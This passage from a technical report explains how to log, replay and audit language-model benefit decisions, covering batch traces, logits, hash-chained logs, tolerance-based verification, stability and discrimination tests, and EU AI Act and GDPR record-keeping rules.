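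| Decoding rule, temperature, length limit and stop conditions | They determine which tokens the model produces and when it stops |
| Seed and random-number state | They repeat the draws if the office uses random sampling |
| Versions of the engine, libraries and driver | An update can install different kernels |
| Attention backend | Different kernels add in different orders |
| Chip type, number of chips and parallel layout | They change how the server splits and combines sums |
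| Prefix caching, chunked prefill and speculative decoding | They change how the server divides the work |

Quantization means storing a model's weights in fewer bits. When Verma compared a mixture-of-experts model with its quantized version, the router's first-choice expert differed in 31.0% of cases and the set of chosen experts differed in 86.8%, even though the router's own weights weren't quantized. Rerunning a decision on the quantized version would test a noticeably different model.

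The choice of attention kernel can affect a model's output more than the batch does. Wu and Xu compared a textbook implementation of attention with a fused one, which keeps intermediate results in 32 bits. When the whole model used 32-bit numbers, every logit agreed to within 0.0001. In bfloat16, the largest logit change averaged 2.08, and the first token changed on 8.0% of prompts, compared with 1.0% when a prompt was put in a batch of 50.

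Researchers often don't report which software ran the model. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues of machine-learning papers that used locally run language models. Only about 36% of the papers that released no code named the serving engine. In the same study, one model's accuracy on school mathematics varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines.

Wu and Xu propose making such records a condition of service, in what they call a kernel contract. Each clause limits how far a serving set-up may drift from a reference set-up. It specifies how drift is measured, the limit, the kinds of request covered, the share of requests that may exceed the limit, and what the operator must do after a violation, from logging it to returning to the reference set-up.

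Some of the contract's clauses limit changes in logits, visible behaviour, or speed and memory use. Its observability clauses require each set-up to log its build (the engine and library versions, attention backend, quantization and hardware) and the shapes of its requests. They also require a replay test, which runs the same inputs again under the same batch schedule and compares the logits. Wu and Xu suggest a hard limit on the difference between two replays. They would also log hashes of the weights, the serving build and the contract at each release, so that an engineer can trace a later change to one of the three.

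The replay test is the most useful part for an auditor because it would show, before anyone disputes a decision, whether the logged fields are sufficient. But Wu and Xu's own batch experiment used a much simpler schedule than live traffic.

Collecting the fields automatically is safer than relying on staff to fill them in. Verma recommends creating the record when a run starts and having software reject any run that lacks a field or uses a changeable label such as "main" instead of a fixed version.

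### The leading logits

The log should record the top few logits for every token of the reply, so that an auditor can find near-ties without running the model. The verdict's logits alone are not enough, because a near-tie early in the reasons can determine a verdict that later looks certain.

Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, work as well as logits. At temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because each log-probability is the token's logit minus an amount that is the same for every token. If APPROVE has a probability of 51.56% and REFER 48.44%, their log-probabilities are −0.6624 and −0.7249, and the margin is 0.0625, one bfloat16 grid step.

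The chosen token's log-probability alone gives only a lower bound on the margin. If the chosen token has probability *p*, no other token can have a probability above 1 − *p*, so for *p* above one half the margin is at least ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This bound is 2.2 at *p* = 0.9 and falls to zero at *p* = 0.5, where the true margin could be zero or any larger value.

### Recording a batched prompt

If the office judges 25 applications in one prompt, each verdict depends on all 25 files, their order and the earlier verdicts. The exact prompt and raw reply contain all of this, so the office can store them once. Each of the 25 decision records can then point to that copy and give the application's slot number. The office should also record how it formed the group, for example by arrival time or at random.

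If 25 applications share a log entry and the office later has to delete one applicant's file, it can no longer rerun the other 24 decisions. Sharing an entry also prevents the office from showing an applicant the full prompt without revealing the other files. These are further reasons for using one application per prompt.

### Recording the serving batch

A batch trace is a step-by-step record of the serving batches that processed a request. The name of a scheduling method is no substitute. Verma points out that a label such as "continuous" doesn't reveal which batch shapes actually occurred. For each pass, the trace needs:

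| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of new tokens from each request | Sets the number of rows in the matrix multiplications |
| Length of each request's cached sequence | Can change how the attention kernel splits its sums |
| Order of the requests | Some attention kernels and all-reduce methods depend on position |
| Padded size | Dummy rows change the shape |
| Boundaries of each prompt chunk | Can change how the kernel groups a prompt's tokens |
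| Length and origin of any cached prefix | Another pass computed those keys and values |
| Expert assignments, for some mixture-of-experts models | Neighbours' tokens can displace the request's own |

To use the trace, an engineer would rerun all 150 passes in order, because later passes read the keys and values that earlier ones leave in the cache. The engineer could replace the other requests in each batch with dummy text of the same length. That should be enough for a dense model, since evidence suggests other requests affect the numbers only through their shapes.

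With prefix caching, the keys and values for the office's instructions come from an earlier request, possibly the day before, and the batch at that time determined how the chip rounded them. The engineer therefore also needs the shape of that earlier pass or a saved copy of its results. At the 800 kilobytes per token that Kwon and colleagues calculated for an older model, a copy of 896 cached tokens would take about 717 megabytes. The office would need one copy each time the server filled the cache, not one per applicant. A simpler solution is to compute the instructions alone, in the same chunks, whenever the server fills the cache, so that every copy is identical.

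For mixture-of-experts models whose experts have limited capacity, a log must record more than shapes. Even storing the neighbours' text might not be enough, because a neighbour's routing depends on its own cached numbers, which came from earlier batches with other neighbours. An exact reconstruction could therefore require the requests from a long chain of earlier batches. Recording which experts processed the application's own tokens, and which tokens the server dropped, avoids this. The engineer then needs serving software that can force the same routing during a replay. Verma mentions replayable routing as an option for engines that support it, but didn't test it or measure its overhead.

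Verma's results also show why expert assignments are worth recording. In repeated tests with one prompt in different batches, two mixture-of-experts models gave averages of 2 and 3.8 different replies, while two dense models gave 1 and 2. Verma didn't log the expert assignments, so we can't tell whether routing changes caused the extra variation.

### What batch-invariant serving makes unnecessary

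| Field | Ordinary server | Batch-invariant server |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reply, rules and human changes | Needed | Needed |
| Weights, decoding settings, software and hardware | Needed | Needed |
| Other items in a batched prompt | Needed | Needed |
| Neighbours' lengths, order and padding | Needed for exact replay | Not needed |
| Prompt chunks and origin of the cached prefix | Needed for exact replay | Not needed if the guarantee covers them |
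| Evidence that the mode was on and passed its tests | Not applicable | Needed |

An office that isn't sure whether the batch-invariance guarantee covers chunks and cached prefixes should keep recording both, since the fields take little space. A server whose experts can reach their capacity limit isn't batch-invariant, even with batch-invariant kernels.

The other remedies need different records. With CORUN, the log must record the fixed size of the decode batch but not the other requests in the batch. With LLM-42, it must record the length of the checking window and confirmation that the office marked the request for checking. With MarginGate, it must record the threshold. An office that uses MarginGate or 32-bit arithmetic still needs the full trace if it wants to reproduce the logits as well as the text.

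### A complete record for one application

This record describes an invented decision on an ordinary server. The long files are stored separately, and the record holds their names and hashes, which are shortened here.

```
DECISION           BEN-0004182
received           2026-01-12 10:41:07.212 UTC
result             REFER

PROMPT
text and tokens    file P-4182, 1,200 tokens, hash 5c1e...90ab
office template    screening-prompt v14
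documents, tools   none
items in prompt    1

MODEL
weights            benefits-8b, hash a41f...07d2
tokenizer          hash 77b0...e13c
chat template      hash 2d96...4f18
number format      bfloat16 weights and cache, no quantization
decoding           greedy, temperature 0, seed not used
length limit       400 tokens, or end marker

SERVER
software           example-engine 3.2.1, image hash c802...66fe
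driver             550.90
attention          example-attention 2.4
hardware           one H100 (80 GB), model not split
settings           prefix cache on, chunks of up to 512 tokens,
                   speculative decoding off, batch-invariant mode off

BATCH TRACE        server 07, passes 88214310 to 88214459
cached prefix      896 tokens, computed in pass 88190002
pass 88214310      31 requests, 334 new tokens, no padding
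                   this request: place 31, 304 new tokens
pass 88214311      31 requests, 31 new tokens, padded to 32
                   this request: place 31, 1 new token
   (147 passes omitted here)
pass 88214459      12 requests, 12 new tokens, padded to 16
                   this request: place 9, 1 new token
all lengths        file T-07-88214, hash 913a...b5c7

REPLY
text and tokens    file R-4182, 150 tokens, hash e07d...21f4
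stopped because    end marker
leading logits     file L-4182, top five for each token
smallest margin    0.0625 at token 49, "close" over "below"
verdict margin     10.0 at token 149, REFER over APPROVE

ACTION
parser             verdict-reader v6, last line is REFER
rules              routing-rules v9, REFER goes to caseworker queue
completed          2026-01-12 10:41:11.930 UTC

PROTECTION
previous entry     hash 40bb...d9e3
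this entry         hash f6a2...1c75
signature          office log key 3

LATER ENTRY        2026-01-14 15:20 UTC, linked to BEN-0004182
change             caseworker C17 changed REFER to APPROVE
reason             payslip shows income below the limit
```

The server in this example caches only whole pages of 16 tokens. The first 896 of the 900 instruction tokens fill 56 pages, so the first pass has to process only the other 304 tokens of the prompt. The remaining 30 tokens in that pass come from the 30 requests already in progress.

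An auditor can find the near-tie at token 49 in seconds, without running anything. Because of that near-tie, different traffic might have changed the decision, even though the margin at the verdict was 10.

### How much storage the records need

Suppose each request has 1,200 prompt tokens and 150 reply tokens, and 32 requests share every pass. Over the 150 passes, each of the other 31 places in the batch holds about two requests on average, so the application has about 62 neighbours. Token numbers, lengths and logits take 4 bytes each.

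| What the office stores | Calculation | Per decision | Per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own prompt and reply | 1,350 × 4 bytes | 5.4 KB | 5.4 GB |
| Five leading tokens and logits per step | 150 × 5 × 8 bytes | 6 KB | 6 GB |
| Shapes, written out for every pass | 150 × 32 × 8 bytes | 38.4 KB | 38.4 GB |
| Shapes, as arrivals and departures | 63 × 32 bytes | 2 KB | 2 GB |
| Own expert choices | 1,350 × 32 layers × 2 experts × 1 byte | 86.4 KB | 86.4 GB |
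| Full text of all neighbours | 62 × 5.4 KB | 335 KB | 335 GB |

The log can store the shapes in a shorter form because a decoding request grows by exactly one token per pass. If the log holds each request's starting length, prompt chunks, places in the batch, and the passes in which it arrived and left, software can work out every length in between. The estimate allows 32 bytes per request for this, but a request that changes places often would need more.

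All 32 requests in a pass share the same shapes, so an operator can save more storage by keeping one trace per server. The office then needs to record only a server number and a range of passes.

Longer neighbours raise the last figure in proportion to their length. Even so, 335 gigabytes fits on one ordinary disk, so storage isn't a good reason to leave out the batch. Complete logits would need far more space. With a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens and 2 bytes per logit, they take 45.6 megabytes per decision, or 45.6 terabytes per million decisions.

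### When the office can't see the batch

A customer of a commercial service has no access to the server's batches and can't record a trace. Services differ in what they return with a reply, and their interfaces change, so the office should check the current documentation and log everything that could help:

| What a service may offer | What it tells the office | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
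| A seed setting | Which random draws the office requested | Whether the probabilities were the same |
| A fingerprint, a short code for the server's configuration | That something changed between two calls | What changed, and what was in the batch |
| Log-probabilities of the leading tokens | How narrow each choice was | Whether a different batch would have changed it |
| A request number | Which entry to ask the provider about | Whether the provider kept a trace |

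Matching seeds and fingerprints don't prove that two calls went through the same computation. Tetteh and colleagues pass the seed and temperature to the provider but say this doesn't guarantee identical decoding across vendors. In one of their tests, two commercial models analysed the same system three times at temperature zero and listed an average of 143 unsafe actions, with a standard deviation of 26. The three runs had different seeds, which shouldn't matter at temperature zero. Their tool works in several steps, each using the results of earlier ones, which would magnify any small difference at the start.

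The provider could keep the trace and give the customer a way to refer to it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes signed pointers for companies that can't share their raw logs. The provider signs a reference to a log entry and a few harmless details, such as the model version and file hashes. An auditor can later check that the entry exists and matches, without seeing the rest of the log. The paper doesn't apply the idea to serving batches, but a provider could return a signed pointer to a range of passes with every reply. The customer would still depend on the provider to keep the trace and run the replay. Unless the provider promises to do both, the office can show and re-derive its decisions but can't reproduce them.

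### Other people's data in the trace

A log with the neighbours' full text would put strangers' medical questions and legal contracts into a benefits file, where the office has no use for them. For a dense model, recording only shapes avoids this problem almost entirely. Lengths and times still carry some risk, because someone who already knows when a person used the service might be able to pick out that person's request. The operator can limit this risk by keeping the trace in its own store and giving auditors only the passes they need.

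If the model is a mixture-of-experts model in which the neighbours' contents can affect the decision, it is again better to record the application's own expert choices. The office could also run its own server, so that every neighbour is another application it already has on file. Each file would then stay in its own record, and the batch trace would refer to it by number.

### Hashes can't be replayed

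Many systems protect privacy by logging hashes of prompts and replies instead of their text. The hazard-analysis tool from Tetteh and colleagues does this unless the user asks it to save the full text. It also logs each model call's time, model, temperature, seed, token counts and response time. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues logs hashes of requests and responses, plus an optional short preview.

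A hash can confirm that a text is the original, but nobody can recover the text from it. If the office has deleted the prompt, it can't show the applicant what the model received or run the prompt again. A reconstructed prompt with one extra space gives a completely different hash, so the office couldn't tell an almost correct prompt from the wrong file.

Hashes also hide short texts poorly. If a reply can only be APPROVE or REFER, anyone can compute both hashes and see which one matches the log. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this.

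Hashes are most useful when the office also keeps the text. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the main log hold hashes and edited summaries, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access controls. The office can then delete a prompt when the legal retention period ends and keep the hash as evidence that the prompt existed, but after the deletion it can no longer re-run the decision.

### Protecting the log from changes

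A log is weak evidence if the office under investigation can edit it. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail with three layers. Small programs capture events, such as a change of settings or a manager's approval. A store accepts new entries but no edits, and a set of tools lets auditors search and verify the entries. The trail records each event's number, time and type, the system and person responsible, and identifiers for the model, data and deployment involved.

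A hash chain makes edits visible. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both:

*h*ₙ = hash(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁).

If someone changes REFER to APPROVE in entry 4,182, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4,183. A correction therefore has to be a new entry, like the caseworker's change in the example. A prompt can still disappear from the separate store without breaking the chain, because the chain contains only the prompt's hash.

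A person who controls the whole log could edit entry 4,182 and recompute every later hash, or delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. Signatures make this harder if someone else holds the key. The office can also send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service every hour, which Ojewale and colleagues mention as an option. Anyone who rewrote older entries would also have to change the service's copy of the hash.

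The prototype shows that a small program can write and verify such a chain, but Ojewale and colleagues didn't test whether auditors could use it to resolve real disputes. They also note that the trail records the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another. A hash chain also can't reveal an entry that was false when it was written, or a decision that the software never logged. To catch missing decisions, the office can number applications in a separate system as they arrive and compare that list with the log.

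## How an auditor replays and checks a decision

Suppose the applicant in the sample record disputes January's REFER, and an auditor has to find out in June whether the model really produced it. The audit has six steps:

1. Check that nobody has altered the record.
2. Rebuild January's model, software and hardware.
3. Run the application twice in exactly the same batch, as a control.
4. Run it with the recorded batch trace.
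5. Compare the new tokens and logits with the recorded ones.
6. Run it in different batches on purpose, to see whether the decision changes.

### From the record to the replay

The auditor first recomputes the hashes. Checking software is more helpful if it identifies the kind of fault. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a checker for the logs of AI agents that returns separate codes for a hash mismatch, a wrong source, an altered quotation and a mismatch with the logged events. The checker also reports a fault if its new result differs from the integrity result stored with the record, even when the new result is "valid".

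The replay should use the stored token numbers, because even the same version of a tokenizer may not repeat its output. *TokTier* (2026) reports a bug in a widely used tokenizer that could return different tokens for the same text if it had earlier processed a long opening section of that text. The wrong output had the right number of tokens, so a length check missed it, and so did tests that restarted the program each time. A freshly started tokenizer might therefore produce the correct tokens in June even though the model received the wrong ones in January.

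The control in step 3, which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also used, shows whether the rebuilt system repeats itself.

As a control, the auditor has to fix the batches and run them twice, because the server may group the same requests differently each time. *Exact on Paper* reports that restarting vLLM and sending 3,380 requests in the same order changed 24.6% of the texts and 1.4% of the graded answers. Shuffling the order raised these figures to 29.0% and 1.7%. If two runs with fixed batches still differ, something in the rebuilt system varies by chance, and a later mismatch can't be attributed to the record.

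In step 4, the engineer reruns all 150 passes from the batch trace. If the trace and the environment are complete, every token and logit should match.

### Exact comparison

On a batch-invariant server, the auditor can skip the batch trace, run the application once and check for any difference from the log. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that settles disputes this way, with independent parties rerunning the same request and comparing outputs. This works only if all honest reruns match to the last bit, because otherwise nobody could tell an honest mismatch from cheating.

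When *Exact on Paper* repeated its tests with batch-invariant kernels, restarts and reorderings changed none of the 3,380 texts, but storing the key-value cache in an 8-bit format still changed 3.9% of the graded answers. Exact comparison can therefore expose a change in number format that rounding noise would partly hide on an ordinary server.

*Vosti* (2026) adds a machine-checked proof that each request gets identical results, under stated assumptions about the software and hardware. The system passed all 5,488 bit-by-bit comparisons on seven models. Like the other exact remedies, it covers only a fixed model and deployment.

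### Comparing with a tolerance

An auditor who can't reproduce the batch or the hardware has to expect some mismatches and decide how many are too many. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called Token-DiFR. The auditor feeds the prompt and the recorded reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass and gets the logits for every position. Because the recorded text supplies the earlier tokens, one mismatch doesn't invalidate the comparison at later positions.

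The method also works with random sampling if the verifier knows the seed. Many servers sample by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The same seed gives the verifier the same random numbers. Each recorded token then gets a score:

score = highest total of any token − total of the recorded token.

Suppose APPROVE has a logit of 2.0 and REFER has 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 for APPROVE and 1.1 for REFER. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the verifier expects REFER. The score is zero if the log records REFER, and 0.3, the gap between the two totals, if it records APPROVE. At temperature zero, the random numbers are not used, and the score is how far the recorded token's logit falls below the verifier's highest logit.

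To set a tolerance, the verifier scores replies from servers known to be honest and finds how large the average score can get from rounding alone. Karvonen and colleagues did this for three models on two types of GPU, then introduced faults one at a time. They generated about a million tokens for each set-up.

The table gives their AUROC values (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The values count only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest samples.

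| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit key-value cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's best-known claim is an AUROC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. That figure covers all thresholds, including those with many false alarms. When only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1% are included, the value at 300 tokens is 0.977.

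A benefits reply has 150 tokens, so reliably detecting 4-bit weights would take about seven replies, and detecting an 8-bit cache would take between 20 and 67. The method is better suited to checking how the office's server ran in January than to checking one applicant's reply. It needs so many tokens because a faulty server usually produces the right token. The 4-bit version of this model matched the verifier on 93% of tokens, compared with 97% to nearly 100% for the correctly configured servers used to set the tolerance.

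Which servers the auditor counts as honest determines which changes the tolerance lets through. For the same model, replies from a different serving program, HuggingFace, matched on 95% of tokens, compared with 96% for replies made with an 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left HuggingFace out of their main results because a tolerance wide enough to accept it could also have accepted the 8-bit cache. Their method missed the temperature change when they pooled honest runs from both types of GPU, but detected it within a few thousand tokens when the verifier and the server had matching set-ups.

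A server can make the check far more sensitive by saving a small fingerprint of the model's internal numbers for each token. With these fingerprints, Karvonen and colleagues reliably detected 4-bit weights from four tokens and an 8-bit cache from about 16. But the fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, so someone could write a false reply, run it through the correct model and save valid fingerprints.

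### Checking a model with secret weights

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, which a customer of a closed commercial service doesn't have. Later systems have the provider commit to its model in advance by publishing a code that ties the provider to certain weights without revealing them. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider also commits to its logits, and the audit checks that they are within an allowed distance of a reference. Substituting another model shifts the logits systematically, unlike rounding.

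*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a proof that customers can check without seeing the weights, while the server keeps its normal batching and number formats. The proof covers randomly chosen pieces of the computation, each with its own rounding tolerance. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. This setting is meant to catch a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, and it would miss a single swapped verdict. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens to 10% would raise the number of random checks from 315 to 2,073 and still allow more than a dozen changed tokens in a 150-token reply.

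*Sable* (2026) aims for bit-exact proofs. Its verifier recomputes the sampling values from the seed, checks the stopping rule, and rejects a proof made with different weights.

### What a mismatch means

Like Chu and colleagues, the auditor should compare the two replies only up to the first token where they differ, and check the margin there. In the sample record, the first difference is most likely to be at token 49, not at the verdict.

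| Result of the replay | If the batch was different | If the batch was the same, or the server was batch-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Same text and decision | Supports the record | Expected |
| Different text, still REFER, first difference at a near-tie | Expected noise | Incomplete trace or wrong environment |
| APPROVE, first difference at a near-tie | Expected noise, but the decision was unstable | Incomplete trace or wrong environment |
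| APPROVE, first difference at a large margin | Wrong version, missing input, software bug or tampering | The same four suspects |

If the replayed text first differs from the logged text at a large margin, the auditor should investigate, even if the decision is still REFER. The threshold for a large margin depends on the model and number format, so the auditor needs one measured on the same model and settings.

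The scores for the whole reply help to separate the suspects:

- A wrong model version or number format usually raises scores slightly throughout the reply, and does the same to other decisions from that period.
- A missing input often causes large scores from the start. The auditor can test this by restoring the suspected text, such as an old template or the other 24 files in a batched prompt, and seeing whether the scores fall.
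- An edited reply can have normal scores everywhere except at the edit. If someone changed the final REFER to APPROVE, that token would score about 10 and the rest would stay near zero.

These cases can have similar averages. One score of 10 in 150 tokens gives an average of 0.067, close to the 0.04 to 0.05 that Karvonen and colleagues measured for 4-bit models. The auditor should therefore also look at the largest score.

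An auditor can't tell from a high score alone why a service differs from the reference. When Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, three differed from the reference by more than the 8-bit set-ups did. Two of these three used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. An auditor who saw only the scores could have accused those two services of serving a degraded model.

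A single large score doesn't prove tampering. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, about one token in 100,000 scored above 4. Such a token would be unlikely in one disputed reply, but a million honest replies of 150 tokens would contain about 1,500 of them. Xie and Alanwar also found that, in one of 24 cases, generating a verdict normally and recomputing it in a single pass gave probabilities that differed by 0.47, even though the verdict wasn't a near-tie.

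A perfect match doesn't rule out tampering, because someone could have replaced the applicant's file before the model saw it. The replay would then reproduce a decision about the wrong file. To catch this, the auditor needs evidence from outside the log, such as the applicant's own copy of the file.

### Testing how stable the decision was

For step 6, the auditor runs the same application in many different batches and counts how often the decision changes. If 12 of 300 runs give APPROVE, the estimated flip probability is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%.

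If no run gives APPROVE, the flip probability may still be above zero. With a flip probability of *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all give REFER is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a decision never flips in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its flip probability is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. No flips in 300 runs gives a bound of about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a flip.

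The runs must be independent, and runs in similar batches often aren't. If all 300 runs use the same batch shapes, a dense model will probably give the same result every time, so the test amounts to one run. If they cover only ten different sequences of shapes, *n* is closer to 10, and the upper bound is 26%. The auditor should take the shapes from the server's traffic at different hours and on different days, since the result applies only to traffic like that in the test. The auditor should also confirm that the requests shared batches, which Kadadekar often couldn't do.

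Comparing just two full runs of a caseload is also unreliable. In *Exact on Paper*, one unchanged set-up was restarted three times, and between 25 and 62 of the 3,380 graded answers differed, depending on which two runs were compared. A test that used the pair with the fewest differences as its measure of normal noise wrongly failed the third run. The paper recommends at least three reference runs, including some with the requests in a different order.

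An office can't test every decision 300 times, but it can use the logged margins to choose which ones to test. In *Exact on Paper*, the 10% of items with the smallest margins contained 70% of the flips. The paper ranked items by the 10th percentile of each answer's token margins, because the smallest margin was exactly zero for 38% of items and so couldn't separate them.

### Why a discrimination test needs a batch control

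An auditor can test for discrimination by changing one attribute of each application, such as the name, and counting how many decisions change. But some decisions would change in a new batch even with the same name. The auditor therefore needs a control that reruns the unchanged applications in different batches. In this invented example, the auditor tests 1,000 applications:

| What changed | Decisions that changed | APPROVE to REFER | REFER to APPROVE |
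|---|---|---|---|
| Only the batch | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| The batch and the name | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Without the first row, the auditor might blame the name for all 12 changes in the second. Although the two rows have equal totals, the direction of the changes suggests that the name had an effect. If the name made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur in only 0.6% of tests.

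Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why the total is such a weak signal. Let *f*₀ and *f*₁ be the flip rates when an application runs twice with the first name and twice with the second, and let *δ* be the difference in its chance of approval between the names. If the runs are independent, the expected flip rate between the names is

(*f*₀ + *f*₁)/2 + *δ*².

Suppose an application gets APPROVE in 90% of runs with one name and 80% with the other. The flip rate between runs with the same name is 18% for the first name and 32% for the second, an average of 25%. The ten-point difference in approval adds only 0.1², or one percentage point, so the expected flip rate between the names is 26%. A flip rate close to the control's is therefore not evidence of fairness. Testing whether one name gets more approvals overall can also miss discrimination if the name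 helps some applicants and harms others.

The control has to use the same kind of decision and the same server settings as the main test, because both can affect how often repeated runs differ. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' clinical tests, decisions on intensive care differed in 2.2% of repeated pairs, while cautions about controlled drugs differed in 17.9%. At temperature zero, decisions from three of four locally run models never differed across five runs, but those from a model on a commercial service still did.

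Batch-invariant kernels would remove the batch noise from the test, but even a trivial change to the text can change the decision when two options are nearly tied. A longer name can also split into more tokens and change the shape of the computation. The auditor should therefore also change an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as a reference code, and compare the results. Bellibatlu and colleagues include similar controls in their design, using a sham attribute and rare words.

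### The objection to a single repeatable answer

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that repeatable output is the wrong goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and a server that always returns the same one hides the others. They report that tests with one deterministic answer per prompt underestimate how often models fail when someone rewords an instruction, miss rare but dangerous replies, and hide some abilities that appear as models grow. They also report that reasoning methods that compare several attempts work worse without variation. They would prefer that servers keep the distribution, meaning and safety of replies stable.

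A stability test can't show how close a decision was. If APPROVE has a probability of 51.56% and REFER 48.44%, a batch-invariant server using greedy decoding will return APPROVE every time, so the test will find no flips in any number of batches. The auditor can discover that the decision was close only by reading the logged probabilities, rewording the prompt or sampling many replies.

But the evidence Joshi and colleagues describe is mainly about relying on a single greedy answer, and batch-invariant kernels don't require an auditor to do that. An auditor can draw 300 random replies with 300 seeds on a batch-invariant server and reproduce any of them later. Variation from batching is also a poor substitute for deliberate sampling, because it depends on the server's traffic and doesn't follow the model's probabilities. Joshi and colleagues accept that bit-for-bit repeatability is valuable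 for debugging, checking software updates and certain scientific audits.

An office needs both a replay, to establish what happened to the applicant in January, and repeated runs, to establish how easily the decision could have been different. Neither test shows that the decision was correct or fair. Even if the model gave REFER in the replay and in 300 other batches, the caseworker in the sample record would still have been right to change it to APPROVE, because the payslip showed an income below the limit.

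## What law and standards require of decision logs

If the benefits office is in an EU country, the applicant has some right to learn how the office reached its decision, and the office and its suppliers have to keep certain records. But none of the main laws on automated decisions requires a model to give the same output twice.

### Event logs under the AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Annex III, one of the Act's two lists of such systems, includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The office's system is therefore probably high-risk, although the European Commission has published only draft guidelines on the classification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

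The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. An office that bought a finished screening product would be a deployer. If the office built the system from a general-purpose model, with its own prompt and parser, it would probably also be the provider and have both sets of duties.

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. They must cover events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the article's current wording.

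Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must contain at least the start and end time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the model version or the software, so an operator could meet the minimum and still be unable to rerun a match.

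The provider of a benefits system has to work out what level of traceability is suitable. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the model, dataset identifiers, and a run number that links the model to the process that produced it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or weak oversight. If that is right, the office should also record whether the caseworker checked the file or accepted the model's REFER without checking.

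An office that builds on a commercial model may never see the server's logs. Article 25(4) gives it some leverage by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, adds breaches of this duty to those that can lead to fines. The office could ask for a batch trace in these negotiations, but the supplier could reply that Article 12 doesn't mention batches.

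### How long to keep the logs, and when the duty starts

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

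With a six-month retention period, the log of a decision made on 12 January would last until 12 July, so it would be available for a dispute in June but not in August. If applicants had a year to appeal, the office would struggle to argue that six months suited the system's purpose.

The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but this period does not apply to logs of individual decisions. National authorities can ask a provider for access to its logs. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises some systems directly, can order an operator of those systems to retain any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance.

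None of these logging duties applies yet. The Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. For systems that are products under EU safety law, or safety components of such products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

If a system is in use before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An office that never redesigned the system it was using in January 2026 could therefore have until then to comply.

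### What an applicant can ask

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the office as the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions with the person's explicit consent, when they are necessary for a contract, or when EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards. A public office would normally need that legal authorisation. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a bill separate from the AI Omnibus.

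Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

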